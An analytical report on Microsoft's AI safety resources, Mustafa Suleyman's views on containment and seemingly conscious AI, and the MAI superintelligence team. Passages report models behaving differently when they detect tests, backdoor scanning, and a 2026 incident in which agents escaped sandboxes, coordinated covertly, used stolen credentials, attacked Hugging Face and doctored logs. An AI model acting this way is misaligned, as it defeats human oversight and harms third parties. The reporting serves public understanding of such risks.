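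Cases involving generative AI nearly doubled between 2024 and the year to June 2026. These numbers mainly reflect how much Microsoft launches. If the number of reviewers has not grown to match, each launch gets less attention.

Microsoft has also made the reviews quicker. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and an automated system sends them the requirements that match its level of risk. Microsoft says it added quality checks on the sorting. The change probably saves effort on minor launches and could leave experts more time for dangerous ones. A review in 2026 may therefore take less staff time than one did in 2024, so the doubling of reviews does not imply that effort doubled.

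Red-team operations are closer to a measure of effort, because specialists have to carry them out. Their number rose by half between 2024 and 2025, more slowly than the number of reviews. There was one operation for every 19 generative AI cases in 2024 and about one for every 25 in the latest figures. This comparison is rough because the latest count of operations ends six months before the latest count of cases, and the red team may have become busier in early 2026. The team also works only on the products that Microsoft thinks are riskiest, so many new minor features would lower the ratio without reducing the testing of risky products.

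The number of operations also doesn't measure what they achieved. Testers found that the speech version of Phi-4, a family of small models that Microsoft released between December 2024 and January 2025, guessed personal traits from a speaker's voice in 27 per cent of test prompts, most often personality and country or region of origin. According to Microsoft, a standing instruction not to make such guesses cut the rate to 0.4 per cent. Before-and-after results for every major release would show far more about the quality of safety work than a count of operations, but Microsoft publishes them only for selected products.

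The training figure is the least informative. The 99 per cent refers to Trust Code, the company's general ethics course, which is mandatory for every employee and includes material on responsible AI. A mandatory course will have nearly full attendance whether or not the company cares about safety. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training on responsible AI* also lists, among other achievements from the first report, 33 Transparency Notes, which explain a service's abilities and limits to customers, and 30 tools for developing AI responsibly. Those totals are cumulative, so they can fall only if Microsoft withdraws something.

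Outside organisations do some of the work, which would not appear in any headcount. In the year covered by the 2026 report, Microsoft used ten firms with general experience of AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This is more outside work on frontier safety than Microsoft described in its first report, although it did not publish how many days or tests it paid for.

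### Layoffs and changes of leadership

Microsoft laid off thousands of people in 2025, but the 2026 report does not mention layoffs, so it does not show whether the Office of Responsible AI or the teams around it lost anyone. The ethics and society team was so small that its elimination became public only because former members spoke to reporters, and a few departures from the office could easily have gone unnoticed.

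The leadership has been stable. Crampton, who signed the 2026 report as chief responsible AI officer, already had that job's main duties in 2023. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott still lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. Crampton and Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, both signed the 2025 foreword, but Crampton signed alone in 2026. Hutson may have changed jobs, or Microsoft may have wanted only one signature.

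According to the 2026 report, the office also launched an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, before formal rules exist for them. The 2025 report had already described a "Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies" team that gave early advice on new risks in 2024. The programme may have started with new staff, or it may have given a name and a formal structure to people already doing the work, so counting it as added capacity could count the same people twice.

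Microsoft did identify one area of growth, saying it had "deepened" its investment in employees who build custom AI systems for customers. These employees submitted nearly 30 per cent of the Sensitive Uses cases in the year to June 2026. They belong to responsible AI rather than frontier safety because they deal with how a customer, such as a hospital or bank, uses a system. Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, has built its own platform for testing its image models, but Microsoft has not said whether the people who built it belong to the responsible AI community.

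### Published research

Safety papers are a useful second measure because outsiders can count them without Microsoft's help. A sound count would use one definition of safety research and compare its share of Microsoft's AI papers before and after March 2024. Microsoft's 2026 report describes selected projects but gives no total, so it provides only an impression of what the company's researchers study.

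Some of that research bears directly on frontier safety. One group of researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, behaved differently when they detected a test. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests if the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical or free of consequences. This undermines safety testing, because models may behave differently in use. Another group built a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model during training and triggered by a particular phrase.

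Other projects are further from severe risk. One found that people who used generative AI for a task reported less critical thinking. The count depends on whether it includes that study, and on whether it includes papers written jointly with universities. One such collaboration produced TaskTracker, which looks inside a model for signs that hidden instructions in a document have diverted it from its task. Paper counts also miss research that companies keep private, and a company may have good reasons not to publish the details of an attack that still works.

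### Money and computing power

Microsoft has not published its total spending on safety. Crampton wrote in 2023 that the company had invested significantly in engineering systems, research and people, but gave no amount. The main text of the 2026 report gives an amount for only one programme, a $5.5 million call for work on under-represented languages that Microsoft runs with the Gates Foundation and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Microsoft also supports 18 university laboratories that study AI safety and security and contributes to biosafety grants through the Frontier Model Forum, but does not give the amount for either.

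Microsoft has also not published how much computing power goes to safety. The amount has probably grown, because Microsoft increasingly tests models with other models. In the automated method it described in 2025, one model simulates a hostile user in long conversations with the system under test. A third model marks harmful replies, following instructions written by human experts, and Microsoft uses the results to calculate a rate of harmful output. Each simulated conversation therefore uses three models instead of one, and Microsoft repeats the tests as the product changes.

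Staff numbers are a less reliable guide to the whole safety effort if automated tests replace some manual work, because a company can then spend more on safety while employing fewer safety staff. Outsiders could see such a shift only if Microsoft published the processor hours it uses for safety tests and safety research, along with the hours it uses to train and run its models.

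## What Mustafa Suleyman believed and what he was put in charge of

Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products and research, including Copilot, Bing and Edge. Other executives kept control of the Office of Responsible AI and the partnership with OpenAI. Although Suleyman had warned about AI, he could therefore directly change safety spending only in his own division.

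### Oversight at DeepMind, Google and Inflection

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024) describes him as a public face of the company who spoke to officials about the ethical limits AI needed. DeepMind's first health product, an app called Streams meant to help doctors spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury, then ran into trouble over privacy. In July 2017 Britain's data privacy regulator said that the Royal Free Hospital in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records, and Suleyman apologised.

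In September 2023 Suleyman told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had spent much of his ten years at DeepMind trying to bring outsiders into decisions about its technology. One result was an ethics board at Google in 2019, which took two years to set up. Its nine independent members had no legal power to block a product and could examine only what the company showed them. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Campaigners objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people and pressed the other members to leave. By Suleyman's account three of them left, then she did, and the board was finished within a week.

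Suleyman called the board's collapse a travesty and blamed the campaign. But by his own description, the board would have been weak even if it had survived. Like Microsoft's ethics and society team, it could have objected to a product but not stopped it. His explanation to Wiblin, that power naturally does not want outside oversight, applies to both companies.

He went on leave from DeepMind in 2019 after staff complained about his management. He later admitted he had been "very demanding and pretty relentless." The complaints Bass described were about how he treated people, not about ignored safety warnings. He moved to Google some months after his leave began, left in 2022, and founded the start-up Inflection AI with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and researcher Karén Simonyan.

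Inflection made Pi, a chatbot designed to be supportive and emotionally perceptive. In July 2023, Inflection and Microsoft made the same voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and sharing information about risks. Suleyman's move therefore did not add to the commitments Microsoft had already made.

He had set one stricter limit himself. He told Wiblin that Inflection was not working on AI that acts autonomously or improves its own code, and was not trying to build a superintelligence. He cited safety, and also said the company could succeed without that work. The limit covered the kind of system Inflection built, not its size, and the company planned to train models 100 times larger than the leading ones within 18 months. But in November 2025 Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft, although he promised that its systems would stay limited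 and under human control.

### His views before Microsoft hired him

Suleyman signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* as chief executive of Inflection. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two senior people at Microsoft, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, also signed it, so Microsoft already had executives who shared this concern before it hired Suleyman.

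In *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published that September, he set out his reasons at length. He argued that useful technologies spread in waves and that societies have rarely managed to stop one. *From the Page* (Rowe, 2025) reprinted part of the chapter on this problem, in which Suleyman argued that inventors lose control of their inventions. He wrote that Henry Ford could not prevent road accidents and that the people who designed nuclear weapons could not prevent a nuclear war.

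He thought AI and synthetic biology would be harder to control than earlier inventions for four reasons. They have a very wide range of uses, they improve quickly, they can increasingly act without people, and they let a small group do damage that once took an army. He also thought people in business and government avoid considering such risks because the conclusions are unpleasant, a habit he called pessimism aversion.

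He used "containment" to mean the ability to limit and manage these technologies. Most of the book explains why containment looks impossible, but the last chapter sets out ten steps towards it. Researchers would do far more safety work, and outsiders would audit the results. Governments would slow development at choke points, such as the few companies that make advanced chips. Critics would learn to build the technology, and companies would find business models in which profit does not conflict with safety. States would license powerful AI and negotiate a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Developers would share their failures, the public would press for change, and the measures would have to support one another.

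Diplomatic Courier's review called the steps "generally sensible," but in *AI's Wave*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs found many of them naive. Suleyman had called for an Apollo programme for AI safety. Mitcham and Fuchs replied that landing on the moon was an engineering problem with a clear end, whereas making AI safe is more like ending poverty. They also doubted that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI projects around the world, and suggested that Suleyman was himself avoiding pessimism.

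Their objections are strongest against the steps that need governments to cooperate. They matter less for what a company can do by itself, which is what counts at Microsoft. One of the book's proposals is a law requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research and development budgets on safety. An executive could apply such a minimum to his own division without a law, but Microsoft has published no such figure for Microsoft AI.

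The book also helps explain why he took a product job. He wrote that "credible critics must become practitioners," and thought people who only write about oversight have little effect. On that view, running Copilot would give him more influence than sitting on an ethics board.

Suleyman worried about misuse before loss of control. He told Wiblin that people could soon use AI to cause serious harm, but that he saw no sign yet of a model that would be dangerous on its own and put that risk about a decade away. He still gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that decade. *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (Harris, 2023) is a podcast from the same summer, and its notes list superintelligence "as a distraction from more pressing problems" among the topics. He also thought companies should not keep releasing every new generation of frontier models for anyone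 to download. He conceded a conflict of interest, since the company he ran would gain from such a restriction.

### The Inflection deal

Microsoft announced the hire on 19 March 2024 but did not buy Inflection. Robison (2024) wrote in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* that Microsoft took no equity stake and would license some of the start-up's technology. She suggested that an outright purchase would have been hard to get past competition regulators. Later press reports put Microsoft's payment to Inflection at about $650 million, mostly for the licence. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the coverage that day gave a figure.

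Simonyan came with Suleyman as chief scientist of the new division. Nadella told employees that "several members" of the Inflection team had chosen to join, while Bass reported that Microsoft was hiring most of the staff. Inflection stopped working on Pi as a consumer product and turned to selling AI software to businesses. Hoffman, an Inflection co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board, wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome.

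Both sides gave commercial reasons for the move. Suleyman said that Pi had a million daily users but no effective business model, and that Nadella had asked him to move. Nadella wanted the team's experience with the stage after a model's basic training, when developers shape its tone and behaviour. Those skills can also make a chatbot safer, but Nadella was talking about better products. In his message to employees, he mentioned safety only in the closing lines, where he hoped that AI's benefits would reach everyone "safely and responsibly."

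### What Microsoft put under him in 2024

Suleyman became an executive vice president and chief executive of Microsoft AI, and joined the Senior Leadership Team. In his message, Nadella said which groups would move to the new division and which would stay. The last row of the table combines the message with what Crampton had written about her own position in 2023.

| Area | Who was responsible after March 2024 |
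|---|---|
| Copilot, Bing and Edge | Suleyman, who took over Mikhail Parakhin's team |
| Generative AI team | Suleyman, who took over Misha Bilenko's team |
| Consumer AI research | Suleyman, with Simonyan as chief scientist |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version in Office software | Rajesh Jha |
| Company-wide AI strategy, system architecture and partnerships | Kevin Scott |
| Office of Responsible AI | Natasha Crampton, under Brad Smith |

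Nadella did not mention the Office of Responsible AI. He wrote that there were "no other changes" to the senior leadership team or to other organisations, so Crampton very probably kept reporting to Smith. She still led the programme when she signed the 2026 transparency report.

Scott kept responsibility for partnerships, so Suleyman did not manage the OpenAI relationship either. Nadella told Sam Altman about the hire the day before the announcement. This division of responsibility mattered for frontier safety because the joint Deployment Safety Board was responsible for reviewing OpenAI's models before release. Suleyman told Bass that the world already had several excellent models and that the challenge was to turn them into products. In 2024 he was mainly deciding how to use models that other people had trained.

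Suleyman's seat on the Senior Leadership Team gave him some influence beyond his division, because that group makes the final decision on the most sensitive AI cases. But he was one of several members, and Microsoft does not publish how they argue or vote.

This division of work lasted until March 2026, when Microsoft changed his role. By September, Fortune described him as the executive who led the company's model development.

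### How a leader's beliefs affect safety allocation

To make a company safer, an executive who fears AI has to move money or computing power to safety work, hire people to do it, or refuse to release a product that fails a test. If he can't do any of these himself, he has to persuade someone who can.

The effect of one division on the whole company is easy to calculate. Let *m* be Microsoft AI's share of the company's total AI effort, *s₁* the safety share inside Microsoft AI, and *s₂* the safety share in the rest of the company. The company's overall safety share is then

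*m·s₁ + (1 − m)·s₂*.

If Suleyman raises his division's safety share, *s₁*, and nothing else changes, Microsoft's overall share rises by only *m* times as much, where *m* is the division's share of the company's AI effort. For example, if his division accounts for a fifth of that effort and he doubles its safety share from 3 to 6 per cent, the company's share rises by 0.6 percentage points. If his division has a lower safety share than the rest of the company and grows quickly, the overall share can fall while he is adding safety staff.

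Vetoing a risky feature might prevent more harm than hiring a dozen reviewers, but it takes almost no staff, so it would not show up in any measure of people, money or computing power.

Kevin Scott's case shows that an executive's beliefs can be a poor guide to how a company allocates resources. Montgomery had cited pressure from Scott and Nadella when he broke up the ethics and society team. Microsoft eliminated what was left of it in March 2023, and Scott signed the extinction statement two months later. Scott was not necessarily being hypocritical, since the team worked on product harms rather than extinction and there is no evidence that he asked for the cut.

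### AI that seems conscious

Suleyman's best-known warning since joining Microsoft concerns AI that merely appears to be conscious. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), he argued that developers could build such a system within two or three years by combining existing methods. It would need fluent language, an empathetic personality and a long memory. It would also claim to have experiences, present a stable sense of self, appear to have its own motives, set goals, and act without much supervision.

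His argument does not depend on whether the system has any experiences. People infer one another's consciousness from behaviour because they cannot observe it, so they will do the same with a machine that behaves in the right way. Some will then campaign for its rights. It will be hard to prove them wrong because scientists do not agree on what consciousness is, and Suleyman cited a survey that lists 22 theories. He thought the result would be delusion, dependence and a new political conflict that drew attention away from people and animals.

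He called the arrival of such AI "inevitable and unwelcome." Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, agreed that developers should avoid it but not that it was inevitable. According to Fortune (2025), Seth called it a design choice that technology companies needed to be very careful about. Their views are closer than they sound, because Suleyman also wrote that such systems would arise only if someone engineered them. He expected someone to do so because the tools were cheap and widely available. But Seth's view puts more responsibility on Suleyman, who was then in charge of designing a chatbot with a very large number of users.

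In the same essay Suleyman dismissed the fear that a system might develop deception or runaway self-improvement without anyone intending it. He called this an "unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism," because developers would first have to build in memory, goals and ways for the system to learn by itself. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, instructed to score as well as possible on a benchmark, got out of their sealed environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In his September essay, a year after dismissing the fear of unintended deception, Suleyman wrote that these agents had falsified transcripts and edited logs to hide what they had done.

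The agents had some of the features on his list, including the ability to use tools and pursue goals with little supervision. But nobody had designed them to deceive, so the incident counts against his 2025 view. He seems to have become more worried about loss of control, which in 2023 he had placed about a decade away.

### Containment before alignment

In January 2026 Suleyman argued that the industry was working in the wrong order. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) quoted his post on X, in which he wrote that people treat containment and alignment as a package deal when they are different things. Containment, as he defined it, means setting and enforcing limits on a system's freedom to act. Alignment means making the system reflect human values and act in humanity's interests, which he thought amounts to asking nicely if there are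 no enforceable limits.

In his book, Suleyman wrote that containment required treaties, licences and public movements, but by 2026 he was using the word for a property of a single system. This narrower goal is more practical for an executive, because his engineers can restrict what a model may do without waiting for governments. It also leaves out much of what he had said was necessary, such as a way to deal with competitors that do not apply the same limits.

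There is a good argument for his order of priorities. Developers can check whether a system has permission to use the internet, but they don't yet have a reliable way to check what goals it is pursuing. Limits on access also protect people when training goes wrong without anyone noticing.

A more capable system is also better at getting around its limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in separate containers, but they built a message board inside an internal software repository, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and used stolen credentials and an undiscovered security flaw to reach the internet. This supports Suleyman's concern about weak containment, but it also shows why a company can't leave alignment until later. If containment fails, the only protection left is that the system won't try to cause harm. An executive with his views would probably spend more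 on isolating, monitoring and restricting models, and a rise in that spending would be better evidence that those views had an effect than the post.

### The criticism of Anthropic

On 16 September 2026, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) accused the AI company Anthropic of training its model, Claude, to believe that it might be conscious. That January, Anthropic had published a long document that it calls a constitution and uses to shape Claude's behaviour. In it, the company wrote that it was not sure whether Claude was a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, and that it thought the question was open enough to justify caution.

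Suleyman had three objections. He said the reasoning was circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on text about its uncertain moral status and then treats Claude's uncertainty as a sign that it may have an inner life. He thought encouraging humanlike qualities, such as curiosity about its own existence, would make Claude act as if it had desires and a self. And he argued that consciousness probably depends on biology, since living things have to keep themselves alive and language models do not. He also warned that a system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control.

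*We must not sleepwalk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Suleyman also objected to the term "conscientious objector," which Anthropic uses for Claude's freedom to refuse to help the company. The disagreement is about safety as well as wording. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse an unethical order, even from Anthropic, while Suleyman wants people to keep control of the system.

The objection about circular reasoning is the strongest. If a company trains a model to speak with uncertainty about its feelings, the model's uncertain statements reveal little about whether it has any. But if developers train a model to deny having feelings, as Suleyman recommends, its denials reveal just as little. His argument is a reason to ignore what models say about their own consciousness, not to conclude that they aren't conscious. The biological argument would support that conclusion, but he granted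 that the science is not settled.

Metz's *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times column *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) both report that Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment. Colin Allen, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studies cognition in animals and machines, told Metz that today's AI mimics the brain only in small ways and lacks the nervous system and biochemistry that accompany human emotion, a view close to Suleyman's.

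Suleyman also had a commercial interest in the dispute. Microsoft invests in Anthropic and is one of its biggest customers, and he had told Bloomberg that he wanted to reduce and eventually eliminate what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models. This interest does not make his arguments wrong, and they match what he had written a year earlier.

He returned to the subject in November after many people on X disagreed with him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he was willing to change his mind if new evidence emerged, and said that any company with evidence of a conscious AI must publish it immediately. In that case, he would call for a halt to all AI development until developers could remove the properties that made the AI conscious.

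This promise is hard to apply. Suleyman wants developers to build systems that don't claim to have experiences, so they could not rely on a model's own statements to detect consciousness. They would have to examine its internal workings, and in 2025 he had written that reliable methods for doing so would probably come too late. He has not said what evidence would trigger the halt.

In the same month as the criticism of Anthropic, Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, asked Suleyman about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Suleyman said it was "not really a helpful frame." He did not say that the number was too high. In 2023 he had spoken of a nontrivial percentage himself, and he told Herrera that "we don't want to create something that we can't control." He may have meant only that such estimates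 don't help anyone decide what to do. Still, he offered no estimate of his own, which leaves it unclear how large he thinks the risk is, and therefore how much Microsoft should spend on reducing it.

He proposed that AI companies tell responsible third parties how capable their models are. When asked about evaluators working permanently inside the companies, he listed several obstacles, including the difficulty of finding a neutral organisation. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. The interview appeared on the day Microsoft AI published its code of conduct, which turned some of his views about human control into rules.

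### Consumer Copilot as a test

Copilot is the best place to look for an effect of Suleyman's beliefs before the superintelligence team existed, because he had authority over the product. Earlier in March 2024, before he arrived, a Microsoft engineer named Shane Jones had written to the company's board, lawmakers and the US Federal Trade Commission. He warned that Microsoft was not doing enough to stop its image generator, Copilot Designer, from producing violent and abusive pictures. Copilot Designer succeeded Bing Image Creator, the subject of the ethics and society team's 2022 memo.

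The faults Jones described existed before Suleyman arrived, so he can't be blamed for them. He also wouldn't deserve credit for every later improvement, because a public complaint to a regulator gives any company a reason to act. A change that went beyond what the complaint required, such as a new test that could delay the release of an image model, would be evidence of his own effect. There is no public account of him making such a change in response to Jones.

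His choices about relationships between people and chatbots are better evidence, because he had written about the subject and choosing differently could have made money. In October 2025, shortly after Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, Suleyman said that Microsoft would not offer such a service. This veto was in an area he controlled and matched his stated beliefs. Its effect is uncertain, though, because Microsoft sells software to schools, governments and large companies, and would very likely have avoided erotica under any other executive.

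His position would be harder to maintain on companionship. His 2025 essay cited a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy were the most common use. Fortune noted that companies have a commercial motive to build some of the features he warned about. He wanted an AI that presents itself only as an AI, never claims to suffer, and sometimes breaks the illusion to remind users what it is. He wrote that his team at Microsoft AI was working on guardrails for a responsible AI personality.

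But he never proposed giving up the features that make a chatbot feel like a companion. He called long memory and the ability to act for a user desirable if developers handled them carefully. In October 2025, the month he ruled out erotica, Microsoft gave Copilot a longer memory of past conversations and an optional animated character called Mico, which reacts to the user's voice. Both make the product more personal, and memory is on his list of ingredients of seemingly conscious AI. They are consistent with his position, because he objected to chatbots that claim feelings, not to ones that are pleasant to talk to. Yet users may become attached to a friendly character that remembers them even if it never claims to feel anything.

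Outsiders could test whether his guardrails worked by asking successive versions of Copilot the same questions about its feelings and counting how often it claimed to have any. Evidence on users' attachment to Copilot would have to come from Microsoft, which knows how long people talk to it and how often they return to it when they are distressed. Microsoft does not appear to have published either measure for the period when Suleyman ran the product.

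## What the superintelligence team was built and staffed to do

Suleyman formed the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025 to build Microsoft's own advanced models. He described its goal as limited, controllable AI for fields such as medicine and energy. MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model the team introduced in June 2026, is a general system for mathematics, coding and business use. Microsoft tested the model at length for harmful answers but not for dangerous capabilities. The company has not published how many of the team's staff work on safety.

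### The OpenAI contract

Microsoft could not have formed such a team much earlier because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) on its own. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, and therefore the model's size. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Microsoft could still develop smaller language models and systems for images and voice, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*.

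Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025. The new terms let Microsoft pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Microsoft also kept its access to OpenAI's technology, with rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*.

By then, Microsoft AI had spent about a year on what Suleyman called a self-sufficiency effort. It unveiled its first large MAI models in August 2025, but they fell short of the competition, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. The new contract let Microsoft expand this work. It also gave Suleyman's division a new responsibility, because under the cap, OpenAI had been responsible for building the largest models and making them safe.

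### What Suleyman meant by humanist superintelligence

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, defined the goal as very advanced AI that always works for people. It would solve particular problems, tend to specialise in one field and have only limited freedom to act by itself. He contrasted this with a system that keeps learning how to learn, improving until it far exceeds people at everything. He wrote that every lab and government would have to contain and align such a system indefinitely, and that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee its safety.

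Suleyman's safety argument rests mostly on specialisation. He thought a series of systems, each built for one field, would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". A system that only diagnoses illnesses has few ways to cause harm outside medicine, and doctors can check its conclusions. The argument weakens as a system becomes more general, because a model that can write software and use tools can be used in many ways its developers did not intend.

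The essay gave three examples of what the team might build. Two, medical diagnosis and cheap clean energy, fit the definition fairly well. The third, an AI companion for everyone, seems hard to specialise, because helping people learn, get things done and feel supported would require broad knowledge and a detailed picture of each user's life.

Suleyman accepted that human control would make models somewhat less capable. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put control ahead of maximum capability. One example was that people should be able to control models in language they understand, whereas today's models process words as long lists of numbers that people can't read. Albergotti also noted that business customers want predictable software, which gave Microsoft a commercial reason to favour controllable models,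 though he thought Suleyman's concern about safety was genuine. Both motives lead to similar promises, so it is hard to tell from the promises alone which one matters more.

The team was allowed from the start to work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly helps to build better AI, even though this was the ability that worried Suleyman most. He had not pursued it at Inflection, and his essay had named continuous self-improvement as the reason that containment would never be finished. In November 2025 he told Axios that performance gains would come from RSI and added, "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should." He said there had to be constraints, but Axios quoted no specific limit on this work.

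### From medical diagnosis to general models

The essay's best example of specialised AI was MAI-DxO, a medical "orchestrator", Microsoft's term for a system that coordinates the steps of a diagnosis. Microsoft tested it on Case Challenges, difficult diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Suleyman wrote that it solved 85 per cent of them, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at most and ordered many more expensive tests. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the work predates the team. The published cases also have established answers, while a case in a clinic may not.

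*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report by Microsoft AI's superintelligence team, describes a model with about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, of which it uses about 35 billion at a time. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using about 8,000 Nvidia processors, without training it to copy the outputs of other companies' models. It then trained three specialist versions, one for mathematics and science, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and merged them into one general model.

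The model was strongest in mathematics and coding. It scored 97 per cent on a 2025 American school mathematics competition and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 per cent. On two medical tests it scored 35 and 43, compared with 38 and 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), nevertheless called the model a step towards humanist superintelligence. It also links to a cybersecurity model and to versions of MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel.

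Microsoft could argue that it needs a good general model before it can make specialised ones. Ali Farhadi, who now leads the team, talked to Foley about tuning its models for specific industries. But a model tuned for hospitals probably keeps most of its general abilities, so it is not narrow in the sense that made the essay's safety argument plausible. Instead, its safety would have to come from limits on what it can access. In November 2025 Suleyman expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, so its first releases may not show what it will eventually specialise in.

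### Who moved to the team and whom it hired

Microsoft started the team largely with people it already employed. Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist, and other leaders and researchers from Microsoft AI moved with him. Goldman and Kahn reported that the team also included researchers Microsoft had hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving employees within the division does not add staff to safety work unless their jobs change. Suleyman told Axios that he was expanding the team and wanted people with more ability in fundamental research.

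On the day of the announcement, Suleyman (2025), in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, promised recruits that the mission was to build "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control". The notice listed five hiring areas:

- pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text;
- post-training, which shapes how the model behaves;
- multimodal work, which covers images and sound as well as text;
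- infrastructure;
- products.

Safety was not among the specialties advertised. The team may still have hired people for safety, because post-training includes much of the work of teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. The MAI-Thinking-1 report also describes red teamers inside Microsoft AI, including safety researchers. But a company that wanted specialists in containment or alignment would normally advertise for them by name, especially while presenting safety as what set the team apart.

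Microsoft named a chief scientist when it announced the team, but no head of safety. The technical report credits the Microsoft AI team as a whole and does not identify a separate safety group with its own leader. If such a group exists, outsiders cannot tell whether its head can delay a release or must persuade the managers responsible for the model's performance to do so.

The best-known later hire was also a research leader. In March 2026 Microsoft recruited Farhadi, former chief executive of the research institute Ai2, to work under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. GeekWire reported that other former Ai2 researchers also joined the team.

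Microsoft has not published the team's size, the share of it devoted to safety, the number of safety staff, or the computing power they use. Suleyman declined to tell Goldman and Kahn how many processors the team had.

As the team grows, the share of its staff working on safety depends on the mix of new hires. Suppose a team of 100 people, 10 of whom work on safety, hires another 90, 5 of whom work on safety. The number of safety staff grows by half, to 15, but their share of the team falls from 10 per cent to 7.9 per cent.

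To keep the share at 10 per cent, the team would have had to hire 9 safety staff among the 90. In general, if a team has *S* safety staff among *T* people and hires *h* more, of whom *s* work on safety, the share falls exactly when

*s/h < S/T*.

An outsider could estimate *s/h* by sorting a year of job advertisements into safety and other work, though advertisements miss transfers and people Microsoft recruits directly. To tell whether the share had risen or fallen, the outsider would also need the starting share, *S/T*, which only Microsoft knows.

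The technical report contains one figure that resembles a safety share. When Microsoft AI merged the three specialist versions of MAI-Thinking-1, examples of general helpfulness and safety made up 33 per cent of the training examples but only 2 per cent of the text, because answers to mathematics and coding problems are much longer. Microsoft AI found that this imbalance did not harm helpfulness or safety. The figure combines safety with helpfulness and covers only one stage of training, so it is weak evidence of the staff or computing power devoted to safety.

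### The March 2026 reorganisation

On 17 March 2026 Microsoft took Copilot away from Suleyman and told him to concentrate on models. Microsoft published the messages that Nadella and Suleyman each sent to employees, with slight edits to Suleyman's. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* said that the consumer and business versions of Copilot would become one organisation under Jacob Andreou, who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI. Andreou would report to Nadella, and secondarily to Suleyman. Suleyman kept a seat on a new five-person Copilot leadership team and said he would stay involved in much of Microsoft AI's daily work.

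The reorganisation had commercial causes. *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot* (Panda, 2026) attributed it to slower adoption than Microsoft had expected. The Indian Express cited estimates by the analytics company Sensor Tower that the Copilot app had just over 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Google's Gemini. The Decoder also pointed to Microsoft's reliance on Anthropic for an important part of its software, since Microsoft had adapted Anthropic's technology to build a new product, Copilot Cowork.

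Nadella said the model work aimed to improve results on evaluations, lower costs, meet the needs of business customers, and produce research breakthroughs. Suleyman repeated the aims of lowering costs and serving business customers, and added that Microsoft would build "truly SOTA models", meaning models as good as any in the world. He said Microsoft had settled its long-term plan for computing power, but did not mention how much of that power would go to safety.

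Neither Nadella's message nor Suleyman's contains the word "safety". Nadella wrote that Suleyman would keep human control at the centre of the work, along with people's agency and economic opportunity. Suleyman's message does not mention containment, alignment or human control. Four months earlier, he had written that people's long-term interests should take clear priority over any research agenda, and that avoiding harm came before accelerating.

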